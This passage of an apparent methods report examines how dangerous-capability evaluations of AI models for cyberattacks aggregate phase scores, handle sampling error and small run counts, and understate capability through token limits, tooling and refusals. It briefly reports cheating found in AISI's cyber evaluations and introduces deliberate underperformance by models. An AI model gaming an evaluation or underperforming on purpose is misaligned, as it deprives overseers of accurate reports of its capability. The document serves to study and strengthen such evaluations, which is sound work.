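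The break-even weight for lateral movement depends on where the extra weight comes from. If the evaluator starts from equal weights and takes it all from reconnaissance, the verdict flips when the weight on lateral movement passes 0.38. If the evaluator takes it all from privilege escalation, the verdict never flips, because moving the full 0.20 still leaves a score of 0.65.

The effect of the weights also depends on the aggregation rule. In a weighted geometric mean, the evaluator raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Under this rule, that verdict flips when lateral movement has just over 40% of the weight and the other four phases share the rest equally. Weights don't affect the minimum, as long as every phase has some weight.

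### Google DeepMind's cost-based method

Rodriguez and colleagues propose judging a model by how much it reduces attackers' costs across a fixed set of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their set contains seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection (abusing a website's database queries), zero-day attacks (using flaws nobody has yet reported) and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages). They chose these based on how common and severe they are and how much AI is likely to help.

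The next step is to estimate the time and money each phase takes. Rodriguez and colleagues selected 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google, who each assessed two of them. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much in direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. They gave ranges, rated their confidence and estimated the least a sophisticated attacker might need. When two experts had assessed the same attack, they saw each other's reasoning and could revise their estimates. For the other attacks, a second expert commented on the first one's assessment.

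Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share of the total. They call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | Share of the summed average costs (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 25% |
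| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 5% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 63% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 2% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 2% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 1% |

The two sets of shares differ because averaging the percentages counts each attack equally, while averaging the dollars gives the most expensive attacks the most weight. Weaponization ranks first by the first method, and actions on objectives ranks first by the second, with 63%. Most of that 63% comes from one case, the 2020 espionage campaign that spread through software from the company SolarWinds. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and the phase's average share falls from 17.60% to 11.00%.

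Under the framework, tests at these bottlenecks should measure cost reduction, such as time saved, the expertise a user still needs and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Rodriguez and colleagues reported only how often it succeeded. The framework's last step combines the measures into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more a model could disrupt the economics of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the score and no value for any model, so nobody can recalculate it with different weights.

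The phase costs and the difficulty ratings of the test challenges are expert estimates. Choosing the 13 attacks also took judgement, because companies may overstate their losses and damage to their suppliers is easy to underestimate. The records of real breaches and AI misuse are observations, but the cost shares do not come from them. The paper gives one average with and without SolarWinds, but does not otherwise test how sensitive its conclusions are to the estimates. It could have used the ranges and confidence ratings the experts had already supplied to check whether the bottlenecks would change.

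The survey's costs can still serve as weights for the running example if we roughly match its phases to the example's. In the table below, initial access takes the weights for weaponization, delivery and exploitation, while privilege escalation and lateral movement split the weights for installation and for command and control.

| Basis for the weights | Reconnaissance | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement | Final objective | Composite score (own calculation) |
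|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Average shares of cost | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Average costs in dollars | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Emphasis on lateral movement | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Half on lateral movement | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.59 |

Some rows do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding. The two sets of cost weights differ on which phase matters most, but both raise the composite score and give little weight to lateral movement, the only phase below the cut-off. The matching is crude, but even if lateral movement were given all the weight for installation and command and control, its weight would be less than 0.10, far below the break-even value of 0.48. Large differences in weights therefore need not change the verdict.

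### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a US consultancy, publishes an index that combines two scores with equal weights. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far the model gets in an attack on a test network, both with and without a stolen login. The Cyber Weapon Index is their plain average:

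CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. The press release that announced the index on 2 September also launched Vellox Labs Guile, the firm's product for defending against autonomous AI attacks (Booz Allen, 2026). This is a reason for caution about the report's more urgent claims, such as its forecast that most models will be able to carry out a full attack within six months. It matters less for testing the weights, because the report lists both component scores for 18 models.

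The next table shows the index recalculated for the nine highest-ranked models, first with a quarter of the weight on vulnerability research and then with three quarters.

| Model | VRS | KCAS | Published index | 25% on VRS (own calculation) | 75% on VRS (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 83.0 | 77.0 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
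| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | 47.0 | 29.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | 43.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 | 39.5 | 28.5 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | 33 | 34.3 | 30.8 |

The top three stay in the same order, but the models below them change places. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 tie on 38 only because the weights are equal. With 25% of the weight on vulnerability research, Muse Spark is fourth and Kimi eighth. With 75%, Kimi is fourth and Muse Spark shares seventh place with Claude Opus 4.8. Because the component scores are whole numbers, rounding alone could move the weight at which Muse Spark and Kimi tie to anywhere between about 47% and 53%.

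Claude Mythos leads under any weighting because it has the highest score on both components. Its index can't fall below 74, and no other model's can rise above 56. With a cut-off of 60, it would therefore be the only model to cross, whatever the weights. With a cut-off of 50, it would be the only model to cross at equal weights, but Grok-4.5 would also cross if vulnerability research had less than about 42% of the weight. If attack progress had all the weight, five models would cross.

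These cut-offs are illustrative, since Booz Allen does not set one for the index. On 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) extended the index to 30 models and announced that three had reached "the autonomous frontier capability", but did not define the label or tie it to a minimum score. The weights given to the two components matter only if the label depends on the index rather than on completing an attack. In that case, other weights could change which models receive it, unless those models are as far ahead as Mythos was in September. Claude Opus 5, the new leader, probably is that far ahead, since it set a new high for finding flaws in real software and took full control of the test network in every attempt.

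The September results suggest that the label depends on how reliably a model completes the attack. The report's table lists four models as achieving the final objective, but the text describes only Mythos as able to execute a full attack. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, notes the same mismatch in a revised ranking published a week later, which listed five models, and concludes that two of the five completed the attack reliably and three only occasionally. If so, the verdict for those three depends on whether "can" means "sometimes" or "reliably", even if the weights stay the same.

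Outsiders can reweight the two components but not the stages within the attack score, because the report describes that score only as points for how far a model progresses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 but got no further than obtaining credentials, while Kimi K3 scored 38 and reached lateral movement. The score evidently reflects more than the furthest stage reached, perhaps because it combines repeated runs under two conditions. The attack score can also mix ability with willingness, since a model that refuses to attack scores low however capable it is.

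Averaging the two components also assumes that weakness in one should count against strength in the other. That does not suit OpenAI's thresholds, which join similar routes with "or", so that meeting one is enough. An evaluator using the index for these thresholds should compare each component with its own cut-off before discussing weights.

### Testing a range of weights

An evaluator can find out whether phase weights affect the verdict without settling on one set. They need only decide what the weights represent and set the lowest and highest defensible value for each phase. As with a decision to leave out a phase, they should do this before anyone sees the scores. If experts disagree, the evaluator should set the range to cover their differing values instead of averaging them.

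To find the lowest composite score within those ranges, the evaluator first gives every phase its lowest allowed weight. The remaining weight goes to the lowest-scoring phase until it reaches its highest allowed weight, then to the next lowest, and so on. Assigning the remaining weight in the opposite order, from the highest-scoring phase down, gives the highest composite score. The results below are for the running example, with the same range for every phase.

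| Range allowed for each weight | Lowest composite score | Highest composite score | Verdict (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Crossed throughout |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.74 | Crossed throughout |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.595 | 0.76 | Depends on the weights |
| 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Depends on the weights |

In the third row, the lowest score comes from putting 0.40 on lateral movement, 0.30 on privilege escalation and 0.10 on each of the others. Varying only the weight on lateral movement would have missed this flip, because putting 0.40 on that phase and 0.15 on each of the others gives a score of 0.62. If the range includes both verdicts, the evaluator should either justify a narrower range or report that the weights leave the verdict undetermined.

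Counting the share of weightings that reverse the verdict is less useful. If all sets of five weights that add up to 1 are equally likely, exactly 10% of them give "not crossed" for the running example (own calculation). But this calculation includes sets that almost ignore four of the phases, and evaluators don't choose weights at random.

A break-even weight avoids this problem, provided the evaluator also says how the other weights change. For the running example, the evaluator could report a score of 0.68 at equal weights and add that the verdict would change to "not crossed" if lateral movement had more than 48% of the weight, with the rest shared equally among the other phases, or more than 38% if the extra weight came only from reconnaissance. A reader who believes that lateral movement deserves half the weight would then know that their verdict is "not crossed".

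## Measuring how often sampling error changes the verdict

With 0.40 of the weight on lateral movement, the running example scores 0.62 and just crosses the cut-off. This calculation uses the five phase scores as if they were exact, but each is subject to sampling error. An evaluator can calculate how much the scores are likely to vary and how often that variation would reverse the verdict.

### From a count of successes to an interval

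Suppose the model has a fixed chance p of completing a phase, and one attempt does not affect the next. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from p and equals √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of p = 0.45 and n = 20 attempts, it is 0.11. Halving it requires four times as many attempts because n is under the square root.

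In practice the evaluator knows the number of successes but not p, and has to infer p from that number. A common method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. The lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which the observed count, or a higher one, would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which the observed count, or a lower one, would occur 2.5% of the time. Over many tests, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. With few attempts the share is usually higher, so the intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be.

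| Phase | Successes in 20 attempts | Phase score | 95% exact interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 18 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Initial access | 15 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| Privilege escalation | 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| Lateral movement | 9 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Final objective | 14 | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

Reconnaissance is the only phase whose whole interval lies on one side of the 0.60 cut-off. Lateral movement, which decides the verdict under the minimum rule, could have a true rate of 0.25 or 0.65.

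The plain average is more precise because it uses 100 attempts, and good luck in one phase partly cancels bad luck in another. Its standard error is 0.044, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.77, still extending slightly below the cut-off.

### Repeating the test on a computer

An interval shows which true rates fit the data. To measure how often sampling error would change the verdict, the evaluator can simulate the whole test many times. In each repetition, the computer makes 20 random draws per phase, using that phase's score as the chance of success, then applies the aggregation rule and records the verdict. The flip rate is the share of repetitions whose verdict differs from the original. With 10,000 repetitions, a flip rate of 3% would be accurate to about a third of a percentage point. For rules this simple, the evaluator can also calculate the rate directly from the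 binomial distribution.

| Rule | Composite score | Verdict | Repetitions with the opposite verdict (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.68 | Crossed | About 3% |
| Weighted mean, 0.40 on lateral movement | 0.62 | Crossed | About 33% |
| Minimum | 0.45 | Not crossed | About 7% |

The weighted mean is far less stable than the plain one because its score is closer to the cut-off and it relies heavily on a single phase. Each success at lateral movement adds 0.02 to the weighted score, so two fewer successes would reverse the verdict. If an evaluator reports "crossed" under these weights, one repetition in three would give the opposite verdict.

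The verdict under the minimum rule flips only if lateral movement reaches 12 successes, which happens in 13% of repetitions. The other four phases must also stay at 12 or more, and they do so in only about half of those repetitions. Privilege escalation is the most likely to fall below 12 because it starts exactly at the cut-off.

These flip rates assume that the observed scores are the true ones, which the evaluator cannot know. If luck had added 0.04 to every phase score, the true average would be 0.64, and the flip rate for the mean would be about 16% instead of 3%. Luck of that size would not be unusual, since 0.04 is less than one standard error of the average. A flip rate is therefore best read as a measure of how fragile a verdict is, not as the probability that the verdict is wrong. Under the minimum rule, the flip rate and that probability can differ greatly.

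### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Suppose a model's true score is exactly 0.60 in all five phases. It meets the cut-off in every phase, so the correct verdict under the minimum rule is "crossed". In a test with 20 attempts per phase, the model has a 59.6% chance of reaching 12 successes in any one phase and a 7.5% chance (0.596⁵) of doing so in all five. The evaluator would wrongly report "not crossed" more than nine times in ten (own calculation). The plain average would give the correct verdict 54% of the time.

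Sampling error biases the minimum downwards. Each phase score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the minimum rule uses only the lowest of the five. That lowest score averages about 0.47, which is 0.13 below the true score of 0.60 in every phase. To pass under the minimum rule in 95% of tests, a model would need a true score of about 0.80 in every phase.

The bias is largest when the phases are equally strong and small when one is clearly the weakest. In the running example, the expected lowest reading is 0.43, close to the 0.45 assumed for lateral movement, because the other phases rarely score lower. Dividing the attack into more phases increases the bias. With ten phases that each have a true score of 0.60, a test would give "crossed" in only about 0.6% of repetitions.

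In this case, more attempts reduce the bias in the score but do not correct the verdict. At 200 attempts per phase, the expected lowest reading rises to 0.56, but the chance that all five phases reach the cut-off falls to about 4%. Each phase then has a roughly 50% chance of reaching the cut-off, and five independent phases with exactly that chance would all reach it about 3% of the time.

An evaluator can remove the selection effect from the lowest-scoring phase by running a fresh series of attempts at it and using only the new results, because the bad luck that led to its selection does not carry over. The evaluator has to commit to this plan before testing starts. Otherwise, they could use it to keep retrying until the verdict changes.

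### Verdicts close to a cut-off

Manufacturers have a similar problem. Buyers often decide whether to approve a supplier's production process using a capability index called Cpk, which compares the distance between the process average and the nearer specification limit with the natural spread of the parts. Buyers commonly require a Cpk of at least 1.33, and engineers usually estimate it from 20 to 50 parts.

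*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that when the true index is exactly at the cut-off, the probability of approval approaches 0.5 as the sample grows. Measuring more parts narrows the band of true values in which the decision is unstable, in proportion to 1/√n, but a process exactly at the cut-off is still approved only about half the time. The proof requires that one specification limit be clearly nearer than the other. Cpk is itself the minimum of two quantities, and if they tie, the probability need not approach 0.5. The five tied phases above are a more extreme version of that exception.

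Jiang and Yang also measured flip rates on real data from 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, with 32 measurements each. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 random samples from the 32 measurements and counted how often the decision changed. The median flip rate was zero, but 7.84% of the dimensions had flip rates above 20%, and nearly all of those dimensions were close to 1.33, a pattern that an overall average would not show.

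The recommended safety margin shrinks as the sample grows. With 32 measurements and a 5% risk of approving a process that is only just at the cut-off, the requirement rises from 1.33 to about 1.62. For cyber capability, the margin would normally have to lower the cut-off instead, because the more dangerous mistake is to miss a threshold that has been crossed. Limiting the risk of that mistake to 5% for a single phase with 20 attempts lowers the cut-off from 0.60 to about 0.42 (own calculation). Lateral movement, at 0.45, would then no longer count as a failure, but there would also be more false alarms.

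The alternative to a wide margin is a larger sample. Suppose an evaluator wants to be able to show that a phase is below the cut-off of 0.60 when its true rate is 0.45. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a phase that is at 0.60, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. The required number of attempts is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) / (0.60 − 0.45)]² ≈ 67

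The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With the 20 attempts of the running example, the chance of detecting the shortfall is only about 25%. The required number grows quickly as the gap narrows:

| True rate of the phase | Attempts needed to distinguish it from 0.60 (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 67 |
| 0.50 | 151 |
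| 0.55 | 600 |

Sixty-seven attempts in each of five phases makes 335 attempts. Running that many is practical for short exercises, but much less so for tests that would take a human expert days to attempt once.

### Ten runs at The Last Ones

Published counts are smallest for long tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues treat as the best public proxy for the developers' thresholds. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes it as a simulated attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human about 20 hours. The network has four subnets and around 20 machines, and the model starts without any login details, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude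 Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The target is easier than most real ones. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, no defenders respond, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A completion is good evidence that a model can attack small, poorly defended networks. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished six of ten runs.

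AISI has published two different counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the end of April, it announced that the model had completed the range in two of ten runs, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder reported. AISI's May post gives three of ten, without explaining the difference. AISI may have run a second series, replaced a faulty run or rescored an existing one. If AISI ran two separate series, chance alone could explain the difference. Two independent series of ten runs by a model with a true completion rate of 0.25 would give different counts about four times in five (own calculation). Adding the counts to get five completions in 20 runs would be a mistake, because some or all of the runs may be the same.

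| Model and source of the count | Completions | 95% exact interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| Mythos Preview, older checkpoint, April | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, each | 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.52 |

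The zeros in the table follow from AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The table includes only runs that could use the full budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 with no completions in 15 runs, but ten of those could use only a tenth of the budget, so the table counts five. Five failures are compatible with a true completion rate as high as 0.52, whereas 15 would have lowered the upper limit to 0.22.

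All the intervals in the table overlap, even those for the best and worst results, but models with overlapping intervals can still differ in ability. If Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview had the same true completion rate, the six completions in their 20 combined runs would all come from Mythos only about 0.5% of the time. But if GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same rate, the two completions in their 20 combined runs would both come from GPT-5.5 24% of the time (own calculations).

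The improvement from three to six completions between the two Mythos checkpoints could also be due to chance. If both checkpoints were equally good and completed nine of 20 runs in total, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint also finished three of ten runs at Cooling Tower, a second range that the older one could not complete. Anterola and colleagues appear to have combined the two checkpoints in one row, pairing the newer one's six completions with the older one's average of 22 steps.

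AISI's charts of progress through the range shade the area between the best and worst runs at each budget. The shaded area tends to widen as evaluators add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. Readers can easily mistake one for the other.

### A floor that one success always triggers

Anterola and colleagues propose The Last Ones as the basis for a minimum standard across developers. At the lowest level of this standard, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once its full-chain completion rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. This test is meant to keep the result from depending on a single lucky run. The developer must fix the number of runs, the budget and the test set-up in advance.

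The extra condition has no effect. A completion is impossible if the true rate is zero, so after one completion the lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero. It is 0.0025 for one success in ten runs, and it would still be positive for one in a million or at a 99.9% confidence level. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one completion", and its verdict can depend on a single run, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent.

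How readily a model triggers the floor depends on the number of runs:

| True full-chain completion rate | Chance of triggering in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

The probabilities in the table are this report's own calculations. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the floor in 40% of ten-run tests. Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no boundary because a numerical cut-off such as 0.05 would require someone to defend the number. But the number of runs acts as a hidden cut-off, because it determines how capable a model can be before it is likely to trigger the floor. With five runs, a model has an even chance of triggering it when its true success rate is about 13%. With ten runs the figure is 7%, and with 50 it is 1.4%.

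"At least one completion" can be a reasonable rule in its own right. Sampling error cannot cause a false alarm, because a model that never completes the chain never triggers the rule. If a single successful attack is enough to cause serious harm, a developer may also want safeguards as soon as the model first completes the chain. However, the rule depends on every completion being genuine, and in July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator should therefore read the full record of a lone success before accepting it.

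To protect against a single lucky run, a rule would have to compare the lower end of the confidence interval with a positive rate. If the lower end had to exceed 0.05, a model would need three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would not meet this rule with its April count of two but would with its May count of three, so one additional completion would change the verdict (own calculation). The stricter rule would also miss capable models more often. It would miss a model with a true completion rate of 20% in about two-thirds of ten-run tests.

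Anterola and colleagues enter a success rate below 0.05 for models with no completions in 10 or 15 runs. Ten failures cannot support that figure, because a model with a true success rate of 5% fails 10 times in a row 60% of the time. At 95% one-sided confidence, 10 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Showing at this confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a success, since 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

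The small samples also weaken the argument that the first completions in 2026 marked a change of regime. The table of counts contains only 15 full-budget runs by models released before 2026, and if each model had a true completion rate of 5%, there would still be a 46% chance that all 15 runs failed. The step counts are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 11 of 32 steps, so it was probably far from finishing.

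### More attempts or more tasks

The intervals for The Last Ones describe how often a model would complete that particular range. They do not account for how much better or worse the model might do on another network of the same size. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the whole range as one task, alongside a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The model made five attempts at the range and five at each of the 71 tasks. The results from the 71 tasks provide a good deal of information about how performance varies from task to task, which repeated attempts at a single range cannot provide.

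The same distinction applies to phase scores. Twenty attempts at lateral movement might mean one attempt on each of 20 different networks, or 20 attempts on one network. If some networks are much easier for the model than others, attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, and each repeat adds less information than an attempt on a new one. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of attempts:

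effective n = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

Here r is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how much the outcomes cluster by task. ρ is 0 if every task is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always completes some tasks and never completes the others. The next table assumes ρ = 0.3.

| How the evaluator spends 20 attempts | Effective number of independent attempts (own calculation) |
|---|---|
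| 20 tasks, 1 attempt each | 20 |
| 10 tasks, 2 attempts each | 15 |
| 4 tasks, 5 attempts each | 9 |
| 1 task, 20 attempts | 3 |

The 3% flip rate for the plain average assumed 20 independent attempts per phase. With four tasks per phase and five attempts at each, the rate would be about 10% (own calculation). The 67 attempts needed to distinguish 0.45 from 0.60 also have to be independent. At five attempts per task, the evaluator would need about 150 attempts spread over 30 tasks. With fewer than about 20 tasks, no number of repeated attempts would be enough.

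AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks show how repeated runs can stop being useful. Six tasks in its suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Suppose Mythos made five runs at each task. The 95% exact interval for its success rate would start at 0.88 if the 30 successes were treated as independent attempts, but at 0.54 if they were treated as six solved tasks (own calculation). The second interval better reflects the uncertainty about long tasks in general. AISI warns that a larger set could include long tasks that models find harder or easier than these six.

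AISI simulates both kinds of variation when it estimates the length of tasks that models can handle. It resamples the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. A resample can omit a task or include it twice, so the interval widens when the result depends heavily on a few tasks. An evaluator with several tasks per phase can repeat the running example's test in the same way, by randomly drawing tasks and then attempts within each task.

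AISI has also released optstop, a tool that determines during an evaluation where further runs are worthwhile. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it tracks the uncertainty within each task and across the group of tasks, and stops when the estimate is precise enough or has stabilized. In trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. Those benchmarks consist of short questions, so the savings may be smaller for a cyber range that a model attempts only ten times. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the test may be meant to detect rare successes.

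Stopping early is harder to reconcile with the proposed floor. If a developer stops after a run of failures, the model has had fewer chances to trigger it. If an outside tester keeps going until the first completion, almost any model with a success rate above zero will trigger it eventually. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents both problems, but it doesn't increase the number of networks tested. The newer Mythos Preview was tested on two, completing The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten more runs on each would narrow both intervals but leave the model's success rate on a third network largely unknown.

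## Allowing for capability the tests did not draw out

More runs under the same conditions also cannot show how a model would perform under different ones. When AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model was not fully reliable on one of the six longest capture-the-flag tasks. Without the limit, it completed that task on every attempt.

A test may understate a model's capability because the budget is too small, the tools do not suit the task, or the model refuses. An evaluator can detect this under-elicitation only by changing the conditions and comparing the results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured several of these effects, and some are large enough to reverse a verdict.

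### Token budgets

A model's score depends partly on how many tokens evaluators let it use before they stop the test. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, measures the token budget as much as the model when the budget is not stated.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports how AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models on their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An average run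 at the 50-million limit cost around $10, so the expense comes mainly from the number of tasks and repeats.

A tight token limit affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step range, on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours.

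AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models released years apart, and because recent models succeed too often without it for the task-length estimate to work. These are good reasons when measuring a trend, but a score under that limit is weak evidence that a model falls short of a threshold. Even the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on its ranges are probably too few to show recent models' full capability.

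Larger token budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model in AISI's tests levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, as it can in most cyber tasks.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, isolated the effect of the budget by scoring the same attempts under two spending limits. They gave models three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges and stopped any attempt that cost more than $2.10. They then rescored the results, counting any attempt that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure. The higher limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 55.6% to 74.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5's rose only from 91.5% to 94.0% because it solved most challenges cheaply.

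### Tools, retries and further training

A model needs software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep track of its progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two weeks of work to improve this software for one leading model. The work raised the model's score on AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. AISI acknowledges that it does not always do such work for the models it tests and often lacks the access needed to train them further.

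Agent software that works well on one set of tasks can fail on another. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions that Palisade Research, a non-profit, entered with an agent in March 2025. In the first, where the challenges ran on the competitor's own computer, Palisade's agent solved 19 of 20 and tied with another agent, CAI. In the second, it solved 5 of 62, while CAI solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second competition required contact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to handle. An evaluator who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model was weak.

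The 20 attempts per phase in the running example are repeated measurements of how often a single try succeeds, but an attacker who can retry may need only one success in several tries. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For lateral movement, allowing two tries would raise the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.70, which is above the cut-off.

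In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five ways an attacker with a small budget could improve a model's performance: retrying, allowing longer attempts, having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign its working procedure. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 tasks from a high-school competition. Eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40%, from 0.58 to above 0.81. Rewriting the instructions helped most. The higher rate counts success within several tries, so it combines the benefit of retrying with that of better instructions.

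Strong elicitation does not always change the verdict. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers trained a version to be as good as possible at capture-the-flag challenges. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. This is better support for a "not crossed" verdict than a score without the extra training would have been, because OpenAI had attempted what a determined outsider might try.

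### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals can hide almost all of a model's ability. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at Cybench before using any tool, so it scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Readers can use the published scores and refusal counts to calculate how many attempts failed for other reasons.

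| Model, 117 attempts | Successes | Refusals | Other failures | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals left out | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
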